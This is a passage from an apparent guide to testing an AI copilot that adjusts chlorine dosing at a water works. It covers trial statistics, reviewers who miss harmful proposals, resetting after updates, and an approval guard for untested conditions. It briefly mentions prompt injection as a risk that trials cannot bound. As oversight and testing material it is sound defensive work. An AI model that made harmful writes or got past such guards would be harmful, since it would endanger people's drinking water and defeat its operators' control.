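(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

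With 300 trials, p is about 1 per cent. At 20 decisions a day, that would mean one harmful proposal every five days.

| Clean trials | Rate they can't rule out | Time needed at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 4 years |

If the copilot makes one harmful proposal during the trials, the last requirement rises to about 47,000 trials, or six and a half years. Even a very good copilot, with a true rate of 1 harmful proposal in 100,000, would have about a 26 per cent chance of failing the test by making at least one in 30,000 trials.

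Few owners will wait four years, so most of the protection has to come from limiting what a bad write can do. If the worst permitted write raises the residual to 1.10 mg/L, the works could tolerate one every week, and a few hundred clean trials are a reasonable check that the copilot is useful and fairly reliable. That would be far too few trials if a single permitted write could make people ill.

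The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but twenty decisions on one calm day are almost the same decision repeated. If each day counts as only one trial, 30,000 trials take 82 years.

It also assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful proposal. If they spot only half, 300 apparently clean trials can't rule out a harmful-proposal rate of 2 per cent. And it assumes that future decisions resemble the tested ones, so it gives no upper limit on the risk from prompt injection.

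### After an update or a change in the plant

Updating the model or changing the copilot's instructions or tools resets the count to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different version. The works can rerun its saved replay cases in a day or two, including every case that an earlier version got wrong, before returning to silent running.

The record at ENEOS also covers more than one version of the model. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use after maintenance, but its case study says a modified version began operating in April 2022. A member of the plant's team told Yokogawa that the current model's reliability was 100 per cent, which no finite record can prove. He or a colleague also said that if a new model didn't work, they could go straight back to the current one. That option is a safeguard, so an owner should ask whether a cloud copilot's maker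 will keep the old version available.

Changes in the plant can make old evidence just as unreliable. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lost efficiency over months and recovered at once after cleaning, and temperature readings that jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Their AI had learned to correct for a sensor that read 2 °F too high relative to another, so a recalibration could make that correction wrong.

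Rare conditions are hard to test even if nothing in the plant changes. If the river has ten storm days a year, the copilot makes at most 200 storm decisions a year, and a trial in a dry summer includes none. A simulator can produce more storms, but simplified assumptions can make performance look better in simulation than it really is, according to the 2026 review of data-centre cooling.

The works can program the guard with the range of conditions the trials covered. If the trials covered flows from 400 to 700 cubic metres an hour and chlorine consumption of 0.3 to 0.7 mg/L, the guard would require approval for any write made while either measurement was outside its range. A new water source, such as a borehole, would need its own trials even if its flow and chlorine consumption fell within those ranges.
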